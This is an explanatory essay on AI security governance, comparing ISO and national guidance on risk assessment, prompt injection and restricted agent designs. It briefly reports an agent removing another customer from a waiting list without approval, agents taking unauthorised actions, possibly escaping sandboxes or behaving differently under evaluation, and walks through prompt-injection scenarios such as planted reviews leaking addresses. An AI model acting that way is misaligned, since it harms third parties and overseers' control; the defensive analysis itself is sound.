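# Risk management as the basis of AI security governance

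## AI security, risk and the four ways to treat a risk

AI security is the protection of artificial intelligence systems, their data and their surroundings against deliberate attack. The surroundings include the servers that run an AI model, the programs that exchange data with it and the people who operate it. National cyber security agencies mostly treat AI security as risk management, in which an organisation works out what attackers could do to its AI systems, reduces the risks it can and decides whether to accept the rest. Much of the vocabulary comes from international standards for organisations and products of all kinds, where familiar words such as "risk", "safe" and "acceptable" have more exact meanings than in everyday speech.

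### Attacks on AI systems, and harm done with them

In *Building trust in AI through a cyber risk-based approach* (2025), the French national cybersecurity authority, ANSSI, sorts attacks specific to AI into three groups. Poisoning means altering the training data or the model's parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) so that the system responds wrongly, either to everything or to one input the attacker has prepared. Extraction means recovering confidential material, such as training data or parameters, from a finished model. Evasion means altering an input so that the system misreads it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), gives the example of altered images that led vision systems to mistake stop signs for speed limit signs.

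Two more kinds of attack matter a great deal for systems that use language models. Prompt injection hides instructions in content that an AI model processes, such as a web page or an email, so that the model follows them. Supply-chain compromise reaches a system through one of its suppliers, such as through a software library or a pre-trained model that many developers reuse. AI systems also face the same threats as other software. An attacker who steals an administrator's password can compromise a system without knowing anything about machine learning, and ANSSI considers a break-in to the hosting infrastructure a plausible and critical route of attack.

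The catalogue of attacks changes as AI systems change. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin et al., 2026) is a draft successor to NIST's 2025 taxonomy of attacks and is open for comment until 18 December 2026. According to NIST (2026), the draft concentrates on agentic systems, meaning AI that takes actions such as browsing the web or running commands.

A fraudster who has a chatbot write scam emails is using an AI system as a tool, not attacking it, and the harm falls on whoever believes the emails. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) groups the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks such as effects on the labour market. AI security, as ANSSI uses the term, is a different subject, and its paper leaves out attacks that people carry out with AI. The preliminary draft *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for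 Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) covers more. NIST describes the profile's three overlapping areas as securing AI systems, using AI for cyber defence and thwarting attacks that use AI.

The line is clear enough on paper and blurs in practice. Some attackers set out to defeat the safeguards that stop a model from giving dangerous help, which is an attack on an AI system in its method and harm done with one in its result. And if a prompt injection makes a hospital's AI agent send out medical records, the hospital's system is the target but the patients are the ones who suffer. People who respond to incidents have to deal with both. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) covered attacks on AI systems together with harm from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. (SI stands for "super intelligence", the name that some US agencies'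 2026 documents use where earlier ones had AI.)

### The management cycle

Risk is the combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. Multiplying the two gives an average loss, but that average doesn't show how large a single loss could be. Suppose a small company faces two risks each year, a one-in-ten chance of losing £10,000 and a one-in-10,000 chance of losing £10 million. Both average £1,000 a year, but the larger loss would bankrupt the company, so its directors may well accept the first risk and refuse the second.

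Risk management is a repeated cycle. *Risk management* (2018), a guideline from the International Organization for Standardization better known as ISO 31000, gives the usual order of the steps. Suppose, for example, that a mail-order company wants a chatbot on its website. The chatbot runs on a language model that the company rents from a supplier. It reads product reviews to answer questions about the goods, looks up customers' orders, sends emails and issues refunds.

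The company first sets the scope, which is what the exercise covers, and the criteria, which are how much risk it will accept. It sets the criteria before it has any results, so that the results can't influence them. Both choices affect every later step. If the scope ends at the company's own servers, the assessment leaves out the supplier's model. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, found no standard way to list such dependencies when an organisation sets its scope.

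The next step is identification, which means finding and describing what could go wrong, with its causes and consequences. For example, the company might list the risk that someone posts a product review containing hidden instructions, and the chatbot reads it while helping a customer and emails that customer's name and address to the attacker. In analysis, the company estimates how likely this is and how bad it would be. ISO's definition of likelihood allows the company to express it as a number or a word like "unlikely", and to base it on measurement or subjective judgement. In evaluation, the company compares the results with the criteria from the start. Identification, analysis and evaluation together are called risk assessment.

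If the comparison shows that the risk is too high, the company treats it by avoiding, reducing, transferring or accepting it, and then monitors the result. The company may have to return to an earlier step if the supplier replaces the model or attackers learn a new technique. When ISO revised the guideline in 2018, it put more emphasis on this repetition, noting that new knowledge can lead to changes at every stage.

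### Risk to an organisation and risk to people

ISO 31000 defines risk more broadly as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". The objectives are an organisation's, and the effect can be welcome, so the possibility that the chatbot doubles sales is as much a risk as the possibility that it leaks addresses. *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026), a draft that NIST published in October, similarly recommends that organisations manage technology risks in the context of their mission and business objectives, and feed their lists of these risks into a risk profile for the whole enterprise.

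The other definition, likelihood and severity of harm, comes from product safety. ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) set it out in *Safety aspects* (2014), usually called Guide 51, for people who draft safety standards. Harm there means injury to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. Its probability depends on how exposed people are to the hazard, whether the dangerous event happens, and whether anyone can avoid or limit the damage. Both texts are current. ISO/IEC confirmed Guide 51 in July 2025, and the 2018 edition of ISO's *Risk management* stands until the third edition, now a committee draft, replaces it.

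How a company defines risk can change how serious it considers a leak. Suppose the attacker publishes the stolen addresses, including that of a woman who moved to escape a violent former partner. She might be killed, while the company might pay legal fees and a fine and lose a few customers. If the company measures risk against its own objectives, it could rate the leak as minor without misreading ISO 31000.

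Under ISO 31000, a company's risk assessment can include the customer's safety. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Risk Management* (2022), the Indian edition of ISO's vocabulary and identical to the original, ties objectives to the needs and expectations of everyone with a stake in them, and allows an organisation to take its criteria from the law. But the customer's safety is then included because the company adopted it as an aim or because a law required it. Under Guide 51, harm to her counts from the outset, and "the current values of society" determine how much of it is tolerable, whatever the company's plans.

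Guide 51 has gaps when applied to AI security. Read literally, its definition of harm excludes a leaked order history, which injures nobody's health and damages no property, so it misses much of what attackers take from AI systems. The guide covers foreseeable misuse, but it means misuse that follows from "readily predictable human behaviour", and its examples include children and elderly people. An attacker who tries thousands of inputs until one works behaves differently from these users.

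In practice people mix the two. Ziosi and colleagues, who write about the safety of the most capable AI models, take the steps of the cycle from ISO 31000 and much of the content from Guide 51, reasoning that protecting human life comes first there. For AI security, NIST likewise measures risk by how far an attack or other event threatens a system or other entity, and how severe the outcome would be. This measure keeps likelihood and severity but also covers harms that Guide 51 leaves out, such as a loss of privacy. An assessor still has to ask who would suffer from each entry on the list.

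### Four treatments for one chatbot

The mail-order company has found that the risk from planted reviews fails its criteria. It can avoid the risk by not launching the chatbot. More narrowly, it can launch the chatbot without access to customer records, so that the chatbot cannot look up and reveal addresses. The chatbot would then lack the feature that customers probably wanted most.

It can reduce the risk. A filter that screens reviews for hidden instructions makes a leak less likely, though it will miss some. If the chatbot can send email only to the address on the customer's own account, an attacker cannot have the data emailed elsewhere. Other measures limit the damage from a successful attack. For example, staff could approve every refund above £50.

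Unlike ISO's list of treatments, Guide 51 ranks such measures by priority. A safer design comes first, guards and protective devices second, and information for users last. Guide 51 explains that measures built into a product are likely to go on working, whereas guards can fail and people may ignore instructions. By that ranking, the restriction on email should come before the filter, and the filter before a notice asking customers to be careful.

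The company can transfer some or all of the risk by buying insurance or by making the supplier contractually liable for certain failures. The ISO term is "sharing", which is more accurate because how much risk moves depends on how clear and reliable the arrangement is, and the law may forbid some arrangements. Even if the insurer pays the company, the woman's address remains on the internet.

A company can also accept a risk. Acceptance is an informed decision, so a company that runs the risk of prompt injection without having heard of it has not accepted that risk. The decision belongs to a risk owner, the person or body that is accountable for the risk and has the authority to deal with it. The company keeps monitoring and reviewing a risk after accepting it.

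Ziosi and colleagues leave transfer and acceptance out of what they call mitigation, because neither reduces harm by itself. That is fair if the aim is to protect the customers, but for the company's managers both are ordinary tools. Most decisions combine several treatments. The company might restrict the email function, add the filter, insure against some of the loss and accept what is left. Each treatment should also be assessed, because it can create new risks. For example, the filter may be another rented AI model from another supplier.

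### The risk that remains

Inherent risk is the risk before any protective measure, which here means the risk from the chatbot with full access to orders and email and no filter. Residual risk is the risk that remains after protective measures, and somebody has to accept or refuse it. ISO defines residual risk as the risk left after treatment, which can include insurance, while ISO/IEC defines it as the risk left after measures that remove hazards or reduce risks. An insurance policy can therefore reduce the company's residual risk without changing the customers' residual risk.

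Residual risk can also include unidentified risk, as noted in the Bureau of Indian Standards text. The risk owner who signs off on the chatbot therefore accepts responsibility for attacks that nobody thought of as well as those on the list.

Risk tolerance is easily confused with an acceptance criterion. Risk tolerance is how much risk an organisation or a society is prepared to bear for a purpose, and it can stay vague. The company's directors may be willing to accept a little refund fraud in exchange for shorter queues, but not leaked addresses. An acceptance criterion is a rule, set beforehand, for deciding whether a residual risk may be accepted. The directors might rule that the chatbot goes live only if they expect less than £5,000 of refund fraud a year, and only if 1,000 test attacks produce no leaked address. Staff can check whether such a rule has been met, but whether 1,000 clean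 tests are enough is a separate and harder question.

The general documents do not set figures for acceptable risk. NIST declines to recommend any level of risk tolerance because the right level depends so much on the application. ISO/IEC list factors that the judgement can consider, including society's values, cost, and the balance between absolute safety and what is achievable, and say the level should be reviewed when technology makes improvement affordable. A company launching a chatbot still has to justify running it with some risk remaining, and it could do so in three broad ways.

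One answer is to manage the risk by going through the cycle, comparing the remaining risk with the criteria, and having the risk owner accept or refuse it. Another is a zero-risk approach, which demands that a risk be eliminated by design, proof or prohibition before anyone uses the system. ISO/IEC reject this as a definition of "safe" because they hold that every product carries some risk, but the company could still demand zero risk for a particular danger, for example by giving the chatbot no access to customer records. The third answer is a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. The company would have to write out why this chatbot, with these permissions and these customers, is safe enough to run, and have someone else check the argument for flaws.

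## How national guidance puts risk assessment first

Most national guidance on AI security begins by advising organisations to assess the risks of their own AI systems before choosing how to protect them. Singapore's agency offers a method and leaves the choice of measures to the organisation, while the UK government lists measures that it expects of everyone. Six agencies from five countries also advise giving AI agents only low-risk work. None of this guidance is law, but Article 9 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to run a risk management system.

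### The French-led paper of February 2025

ANSSI published its paper for the AI Action Summit in Paris, and agencies from 18 other countries co-signed it. These countries include Germany, India, South Korea and the UK, but not the United States. The signatories want any organisation that deploys an AI system to carry out a risk analysis specific to that system, since a new system can open new paths of attack.

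The guidance describes five main scenarios, which include breaking into the infrastructure that hosts the AI system through the same technical and human weaknesses found in any other server. Attackers might also go through a supplier, for example by tampering with an open-source library that developers have built into larger frameworks. They might use the AI system's connections to move into other systems. For example, a language model that reads a planted instruction could run commands elsewhere on the network, which matters most where the network controls industrial machinery. Attackers might also poison a training database. ANSSI thinks this takes considerable effort, because developers' practices tend to make models more resistant to it, but considers it particularly dangerous where a model classifies images for health or physical security.

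The remaining scenario, human and organisational failure, can happen without an attacker. Untrained staff may trust the system too much to notice when it behaves oddly. They may paste confidential data into a public chatbot that the IT department never approved, a practice known as shadow AI. Over the years, an organisation can also grow so reliant on AI that people can't take over when it fails.

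A security team with no knowledge of machine learning would recognise most of these dangers and could reuse much of its existing work to analyse them. ANSSI describes one attack as plausible and another as laborious but gives no probabilities, so each organisation has to estimate likelihood itself. It should also assess how a failure would affect the whole organisation, not only the department that runs the AI system.

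The most practical advice concerns autonomy, meaning how much an AI system may do without human approval. An organisation should set this according to the risk analysis, its business needs and how critical the actions are. The mail-order company from the earlier example might let its chatbot answer questions about shoe sizes unsupervised, but require staff approval before it changes a delivery address. Human approval also catches ordinary errors, such as invented answers, so the company benefits even if it is never attacked. But approval works only if people read what they approve. An employee with 300 requests a day may stop reading them, which is the over-reliance on automation that ANSSI warns about.

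The analysis can also lead an organisation to reject a system. ANSSI advises first considering how sensitive the intended use is, then whether the system is secure, auditable and explainable enough for it. In a checklist at the end, ANSSI recommends limiting AI's use in automating critical actions on other systems and planning a way to keep working without AI. The checklist also includes self-assessment questions, such as whether the suppliers are financially healthy, whether the organisation could get its data back from them, and whether a malfunction could endanger the organisation. The answers aren't scored, so a company that finds a malfunction could endanger it has to decide for itself what to do.

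### Singapore's four steps

The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore turned a similar idea into a short procedure in *Guidelines on Securing AI Systems* (2024). The agency reasons that people use AI in too many ways for one solution to suit everyone, so it asks organisations to assess the security risks to their AI systems, decide which to address first, put measures in place, and evaluate the residual risk to decide whether to accept it or do more about it.

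In the first step, the mail-order company might list four risks: planted reviews that make the chatbot leak customers' addresses, refund fraud, theft of an administrator's password, and a supplier's outage that takes the chatbot offline. In the second step, it ranks them by risk level, impact and the resources available. It might put the leak and the stolen password first and leave the outage for later, because customers can still phone. In the third step, it restricts the chatbot's email function and requires a second login check for administrators. It then considers the remaining risks, such as a planted review that makes the chatbot give a customer false information, and decides whether to accept them.

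Resources affect the ranking, so a small company may postpone a risk that a bank would treat immediately. This is realistic, but the risk to the small company's customers may be just as great. Unlike ISO's cycle, the procedure also has no separate step for setting acceptance criteria before the results come in. The agency suggests basing the assessment on best practice or on the organisation's existing risk management framework, which may supply such criteria. A company without a framework could reach the fourth step with no criteria for judging the residual risk.

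Organisations should consider repeating the assessment more often for AI than for conventional software, because AI systems learn their behaviour from data instead of following fixed rules. The agency has also published a companion guide with possible measures. Like the guidelines, it is voluntary. Both documents cover attacks on AI systems but not scams, disinformation and other harm that people do with AI.

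In June 2026, after a public consultation from October to December 2025, the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore added advice on agents. *Securing Agentic AI* (2026) recommends mapping an agent's workflow step by step to find the points where an attacker could exploit it. For the chatbot, such a map would show text from strangers entering at one end, customer records in the middle and outgoing email at the other. Each function looks harmless on its own, so a list of separate components might not reveal that together they give an attacker a way to steal data. The agency works through examples with different levels of autonomy, including coding assistants, client onboarding and fraud detection.

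### Frameworks from the United States and Japan

NIST has a general framework for AI and a separate one for cyber security, and is now trying to connect them. Its AI Risk Management Framework covers the responsible use of AI, including harm that AI systems cause without any attack. For cyber security, it refers readers to other NIST documents, including the Cybersecurity Framework. That framework is voluntary and lists outcomes under the headings govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. The outcomes are results, such as knowing which systems the organisation owns, and the framework does not prescribe how to achieve them.

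The Cyber AI Profile adds priorities for AI to these outcomes. Megas and colleagues want it to supplement the existing frameworks, so an organisation that already uses the Cybersecurity Framework would not have to start again. NIST is also developing "control overlays", which are closer to instructions than the profile is. They adapt NIST's existing catalogue of security measures to AI systems and help organisations pick out the most critical measures.

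The profile remains unfinished. NIST took comments on the preliminary draft until 30 January 2026 and held three further working sessions in April and May. In November, NIST's *Cyber SI Profile* page, which carries the project's new name, still listed the status as "Reviewing Comments". *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants at a January workshop raised the need for consistent terms and a profile that stays stable over time. They also discussed ideas for more specific guidance based on risk, with worked use cases. This suggests that some prospective users find a list of outcomes too general to act on, although a workshop attracts people who already have views on the subject.

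Japan issued two sets of guidelines in late March 2026. In the broader set, *AI Guidelines for Business* (2026), the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications and the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry address AI's risks to society in general, including attacks. They advise companies to estimate the impact and probability of a hazard and match their measures to the result. They warn that too little protection could do serious harm and turn the public against AI, while too much could discourage its use or reduce its benefits. The ministries made the guidelines non-binding, partly because detailed legal obligations might hold back innovation and take longer to write than the technology takes to change.

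The other set covers AI security specifically. A subcommittee began work in September 2025 on technical measures against threats such as attackers making an AI system produce malicious output or shutting down a system that contains one. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications published the finished guidelines on 27 March 2026, in Japanese only, after receiving 52 submissions on the draft (*Results of the public comment solicitation*, 2026). Japan keeps these technical measures separate from its general advice on how much protection a risk warrants.

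### Low-risk work only for AI agents

The strictest advice concerns agents. The Australian Signals Directorate wrote *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) with two US agencies and their counterparts in Canada, New Zealand and the UK. The agencies tell organisations to use agentic AI only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and never to give it broad or unrestricted access. The guidance covers both attacks on agents and harm from agents that misbehave without an attacker. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) announced it on 1 May 2026, and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security issued a later version, *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), on 21 July.

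The agencies give no threshold for low risk, so an organisation has to assess a task's risk to find out whether it qualifies. They advise classifying an agent's actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. Reversibility is a useful addition to the usual criteria of impact and likelihood. Drafting an email and deleting a customer's record might be equally likely to go wrong, but a person can correct the draft before sending it. The agencies want human approval for actions where an error would have serious consequences, such as resetting a system or deleting critical records. The designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval.

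Rating a single component as low-risk can also be misleading. In one of the agencies' scenarios, an organisation gives an agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and checks the agent's permissions only when first deploying it. An attacker then compromises a minor tool that the agent uses. Although the tool is low-risk by itself, the attacker uses it to gain the agent's permissions, change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out every action. An organisation that assessed the tool and the agent separately could easily miss this risk.

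The agencies advise restricting agents' tasks, as well as strengthening protection, because they consider present methods of testing agents so incomplete that reliable validation is nearly impossible. Agents may also behave differently when they are being evaluated. An organisation that can't estimate how often an agent will fail can still limit the damage a failure does, so the agencies recommend starting with little access and autonomy, expanding both gradually, and putting reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency. They also suggest asking whether the organisation needs the repetitive task, since abolishing it may be less risky than automating it.

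The limit is hard to reconcile with some of the agencies' other advice. For high-stakes actions, they recommend agreement among several agents followed by human approval, which would be unnecessary if agents were never involved in such actions. They also observe that agents increasingly support critical work in infrastructure and defence. The guidance could be read as allowing an agent to prepare a high-stakes action for a person to approve, or as advising precautions for organisations that the agencies expect to ignore the limit.

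An incident that the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) discussed in August shows how hard it can be to recognise a low-risk task. An AI agent removed another customer from a waiting list to complete its user's request. The user had not approved the removal, and the agent could not undo it. The directorate repeated its advice to keep agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, this time for individuals. But someone who asks an agent to get them a place might well consider the task low-risk, because the person who could lose out is a stranger further up the list.

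### Baseline requirements in the UK and Europe

A baseline requirement is a security measure expected of every organisation in scope, regardless of its own risk assessment. The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) sets out such requirements under 13 principles, from staff training to the disposal of old models. As in technical standards, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. The code is voluntary, but an organisation that wants to say it follows the code has to meet the "shall" provisions.

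Some of these provisions require specific measures, most of which an outsider could check in an afternoon. Developers must publish cryptographic hashes, a kind of digital fingerprint, for the model components they share, so that recipients can detect tampering. Developers and operators must both keep an inventory of their assets and have a policy for receiving vulnerability reports and a plan for handling incidents.

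Duties depend on an organisation's role. A "developer" creates or adapts an AI model or system, and a "system operator" deploys one in its own infrastructure. A company that does both has both sets of duties. If the mail-order company only uses the rented model, it is probably an operator. Its supplier would have to maintain separate environments for developing models, while the company would have to test the chatbot before launch and tell customers how it uses their data. This division spares small companies some requirements that make sense only for model builders.

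The UK government wrote the code partly as the basis for an international standard from ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), also known as EN 304 223, has 13 principles that closely match the UK's. ETSI adopted it on 8 December 2025 and gave national standards bodies until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it and withdraw any conflicting standards. This deadline does not oblige companies to follow the standard. ETSI's *A world first* (2026) describes it as the first global standard to set minimum security requirements across the whole AI life cycle.

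A companion specification, TS 104 216, explains how to evaluate AI systems against the provisions of EN 304 223. Buyers can therefore ask suppliers whether they meet the standard, and others can check a supplier's claim provision by provision. A general statement that a supplier has assessed its risks is too vague to check in this way.

### What the UK code requires when a threat cannot be resolved

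The UK code includes risk assessment among its baseline requirements. Under Principle 3, developers and operators must analyse the threats to their systems and manage the risks, including any security risks that arise when someone adds or changes a setting. The analysis should cover attacks particular to AI, such as data poisoning and membership inference, in which an attacker works out whether a certain person's record was in the training data.

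Developers must also manage the risk from functions that a system doesn't need. The code gives the example of a model that handles several kinds of input in a system that uses only one. If the mail-order company's chatbot needs only text, the ability to read pictures doesn't help customers, but it lets attackers hide instructions in images as well.

The operator then applies controls to the risks it has found, taking into account "the cost of implementation in line with their corporate risk tolerance". The code requires the organisation to make a decision but does not prescribe the outcome. Two companies with the same chatbot and the same list of threats could choose very different protections and both satisfy the provision. This leaves open whether a company should be free to set its own tolerance when its customers bear the harm.

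The developer will not be able to resolve every threat. Prompt injection is a likely example, since the UK's National Cyber Security Centre has warned that it may never be fully preventable. The developer must tell the operators about any threat it cannot resolve, so that they can include it in their own analysis. The operators must in turn tell end-users, meaning the employees and consumers who use the system. The guidance requires only the notice itself, but recommends that it describe the risk and its possible effects and suggest how to address or monitor it.

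Suppose the chatbot's supplier reports that its model sometimes follows instructions hidden in product reviews. The company has to reassess its controls and might remove the chatbot's access to reviews. It also has to inform customers who use the chatbot. ISO/IEC Guide 51 ranks such information last among protective measures, and customers can do little with it except stop using the chatbot. People who have never used the chatbot would not get the notice, even if the chatbot can access their records, because the company only has to inform users.

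Under the code, an operator should also obtain assurance that any outside company responsible for a risk within the operator's infrastructure can deal with that risk. An operator that chooses a poorly documented or poorly secured model must justify the choice in writing, assess the risk, put mitigating controls in place and share the documentation with end-users. Principle 11 of the *UK Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025, full text archived by AGORA) requires developers to have contingency plans for risks they cannot fix with an update.

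Principle 3 asks developers and operators to keep monitoring their infrastructure according to their appetite for risk, and warns that "a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems" even after they apply controls. It does not require anyone to withdraw a system because a threat remains. The government thus expects organisations to run AI systems with unresolved threats, provided they have assessed those threats and told users about them.

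### The case for baselines and the case for discretion

Baselines help most where an organisation is bad at assessing its own risks. ANSSI believes that users still tend to underestimate the cyber risks of AI. If that is right, a company's assessment will tend to justify too little protection, and the company will have no reason to suspect this. A baseline is a fixed requirement, so it does not depend on the company's estimate. It also helps a business with no security specialist, because the business can follow an instruction to keep an inventory without knowing how to estimate the probability of a supply-chain attack.

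Baselines also make organisations easier to compare. A hospital choosing between two suppliers can ask whether each provides hashes and has an incident plan. It would learn less from their risk assessments, because one supplier might rate a risk "medium" and the other "low" only because they use different scales. Auditors have the same difficulty. Baselines also give customers some protection even when the company would bear little of the harm from an attack.

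Discretion over controls is better where uses differ widely. Suppose a shop's chatbot reads one fixed page of opening hours and has no access to customer data. Requiring the shop to buy protections suited to a bank's AI agent would waste money it could spend on securing its payment system, for example. Singapore's agency declines to prescribe controls because uses are so diverse and AI security is still developing. Japan's ministries similarly worry that detailed rules will fall behind the technology. A company might also meet every item on a list and stop thinking, even though its most serious risk is not on the list.

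The UK code shows that baselines and risk assessment overlap more than the argument suggests. Developers and operators must ensure that AI systems can "withstand adversarial AI attacks". This sounds like a baseline, but the code doesn't define how many attacks a system must withstand, from whom, or with what failure rate. The code elsewhere calls for "appropriate measures" and "proportionate protections", and an organisation can't know what is proportionate without assessing the risk. Auditors can confirm that a threat analysis exists far more easily than they can judge its quality. The claims about comparability therefore hold much more for the hashes and the inventory than for the provisions on resisting attacks.

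A sensible approach is to require the measures that are cheap and useful almost everywhere, and to use the risk assessment to choose what to add. The UK government and ETSI come closest to this. ANSSI asks for something similar in public policy, with certification based on shared standards and security requirements adapted to the level of risk. The six agencies also limit what an organisation does with AI, by restricting agents to low-risk tasks however good its protections are.

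| Guidance | Legal force | Who assesses the risk | Fixed minimum | Criterion for acceptable residual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANSSI and partners, 2025 | None; contribution to discussion | User, operator or developer | None; recommended checklist | None |
| Cyber Security Agency of Singapore, 2024, with 2026 addendum | Voluntary | System owner | None; optional measures | None; the owner decides whether to accept |
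| NIST's AI framework and draft profile by Megas and colleagues | Voluntary; profile still a draft | The organisation | None; outcomes to prioritise | None; NIST recommends no level of tolerance |
| Japan's business guidelines, 2026 | Non-binding | Developer, provider or business user | Guiding principles, applied voluntarily | No figure; measures should match the risk |
| Australian Signals Directorate and partners, 2026 | Advice | Designer, operator or other deploying organisation | Recommended limit to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks | No threshold for "low-risk" |
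| UK government, 2025 | Voluntary code | Developer and system operator | "Shall" provisions under 13 principles | The operator's own risk tolerance |
| ETSI, 2025 | Voluntary European standard | Organisations in the AI supply chain | Baseline provisions under 13 principles | Evaluation tests conformity with the provisions |

The last column matters most to the risk owner. A company could follow this guidance, produce a good list of risks and treat the worst of them, and still have no outside standard for judging whether the remaining risks are acceptable. A baseline does not supply that standard either. The company can use it to check that it has an incident plan, but not to judge whether a one-in-a-hundred chance of leaking customers' addresses this year is low enough.

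### Evidence of uptake and effect

There is clearer published evidence of support for the UK's approach than of its use. The UK government consulted on its plans between May and August 2024, and 80% of respondents endorsed the proposed code and standard. Support for the individual principles ranged from 83% to 90%. But the respondents chose to take part, so they may not be representative, and it is easy to agree that developers should test their models. The percentages also don't measure how many organisations have since changed what they do.

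The number of governments that endorse a document is also a poor measure of its effect. Agencies from 19 countries signed the French-led paper, but their agreement on a text is not evidence that companies in those countries now carry out dedicated risk analyses, or that companies that do so suffer fewer successful attacks.

Japan's ministries report one figure for what organisations have done, though it concerns the risks of advanced AI in general and not AI security alone. By March 2026, 25 organisations, nine of them Japanese companies, had reported on how they follow an international code of conduct for advanced AI, under a scheme that the G7 countries agreed in 2024. The reports are the organisations' own accounts, and because reporting is voluntary, organisations with little to report have less reason to take part.

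The UK code's effect is harder to measure than its uptake. Companies that adopt the code may already have taken security seriously, so comparing them with companies that ignore it could overstate the code's effect. Adopters may also record more attacks than before, because the code requires operators to keep logs, which make attacks easier to detect. A fair test would follow similar organisations before and after some of them adopted the requirements, and count successful attacks without relying on each organisation's own monitoring. Such a study would first need to establish which organisations meet the provisions, and evaluations under ETSI's companion specification could do this.

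## Zero risk and why security agencies do not ask for it

None of this guidance requires an organisation to wait until its AI system carries no risk. A zero-risk approach would require that, through design, proof or prohibition. The mail-order company would need a model that cannot mistake a product review for an instruction, or a proof that no review can make the chatbot send out a customer's address, or it would have to go without a chatbot.

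### The UK agency's argument about prompt injection

In a blog post on 8 December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) explained why it does not expect zero risk. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, the agency's technical director for platforms research, starts from how language models work. A model receives one sequence of tokens, which are short pieces of text, and predicts the next token. The company's instructions and a stranger's review arrive in the same sequence, and the model has no built-in way to treat only the company's text as instructions.

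Developers have tried to make large language models (LLMs) distinguish instructions from data by detecting suspicious text, training models to prioritise the real instructions, or marking which part of the prompt is data. David C regards all three methods as attempts to overlay this distinction on a technology that lacks it, and concludes that prompt injection may never be fully preventable. Organisations should therefore make attacks less likely to succeed and limit the damage when they do. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, "it may not be a good use case for LLMs".

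### SQL injection, a weakness that designers could remove

The post is for security specialists who assume that prompt injection resembles SQL injection, an older attack with a reliable fix. Programs use SQL to send commands to databases. Suppose the company's website has a search box, and the program behind it pastes whatever the customer types into an SQL command. A customer who types "tent" gets a list of tents. An attacker types text that ends the search command early and adds another, perhaps one that lists every customer's address, and the database runs both.

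A parameterised query prevents this attack. The program sends the database a command with a placeholder in it, and sends the customer's words separately. The database treats those words as a value to look up, even if they form a valid command. This makes the attack impossible at that search box, however skilled the attacker. A language model has no such separation, because everything it reads is part of the same text.

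Even so, the fix spread slowly. David C writes that SQL injection peaked around 2010, by which time SQL was a core part of many websites but few were protected against the attack. The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away* lists Sony Pictures, LinkedIn and the Indian government among the organisations breached. David C says that websites now rarely have the weakness, though he gives no figures.

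This history also weakens the case for zero risk by design. A developer could remove the weakness from one query, but an organisation with 500 queries had to find and rewrite all of them, and an attacker needed only one that was missed. The organisation still had residual risk and needed an inventory and tests to keep it small.

### How well the argument holds

Current language models don't separate instructions from data. This does not show how often a model will confuse the two, and a model could in principle learn the difference so well that it almost never confuses them by accident. But attackers keep trying new wordings until one works. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, point to computer vision, where altered images still fool models after more than a decade of research. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative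 Security of Prompt Injection*, cites work in which attackers got past twelve recent defences by adapting to each one.

"May never" is less certain because it is a forecast about models that nobody has built yet. Someone might design a language model with a real boundary between instructions and data. David C mostly allows for this, writing that there is "a good chance" that no full fix will be found. At one point he says flatly that the risk can't be mitigated, but the evidence supports his more cautious wording.

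His point about defences holds for the three he lists, all of which try to stop the model from being fooled. It doesn't hold for designs that assume the model will be fooled and restrict what it can then do. He recommends such designs later in the post. So organisations shouldn't rely on the model to resist attacks, but a system containing it may still be able to rule out particular harms.

The advice is therefore to reduce likelihood and impact, and David C suggests how. He likes a rule from an online discussion that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever's text it is processing. Since anyone can post a review, a chatbot that reads reviews would have only a stranger's privileges and would lose its access to orders. According to The Record, the rule's author acknowledged that it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents". David C also recommends logging failed tool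 calls, because attackers will probably need several attempts. He warns against filters that block known phrases, which attackers can reword endlessly, and against products sold as able to stop prompt injection.

The last step, rejecting a language model where the remaining risk is intolerable, is the hardest to apply. An organisation has to know how much risk remains and how much it can tolerate, and the post gives no figure for either. The organisation also has to consider what it would do instead. If the mail-order company gives up the chatbot, its employees will answer the emails, and a fraudster can deceive an employee too.

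The NCSC kept to this approach in August 2026, when it issued interim advice on AI agents after several incidents in which AI models took unauthorised actions. *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the agency told organisations to work out how much autonomy an agent needs and not to rely solely on the safeguards built into a model. It advised running higher-risk agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment with few outside connections. But it warned that an agent might find a weakness in the sandbox and escape, so sandboxing leaves a residual risk too.

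### What restricted designs guarantee

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while they depend on current language models. They propose giving up some generality and designing agents so that untrusted text, once read, cannot trigger any action with harmful side effects. They describe six designs that partly achieve this.

| Design | What it prevents | Cost in usefulness | What it leaves open |
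|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector: the model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Text in the results cannot influence the model | Requests that the developers did not foresee fail | A malicious request can still select the wrong action from the list |
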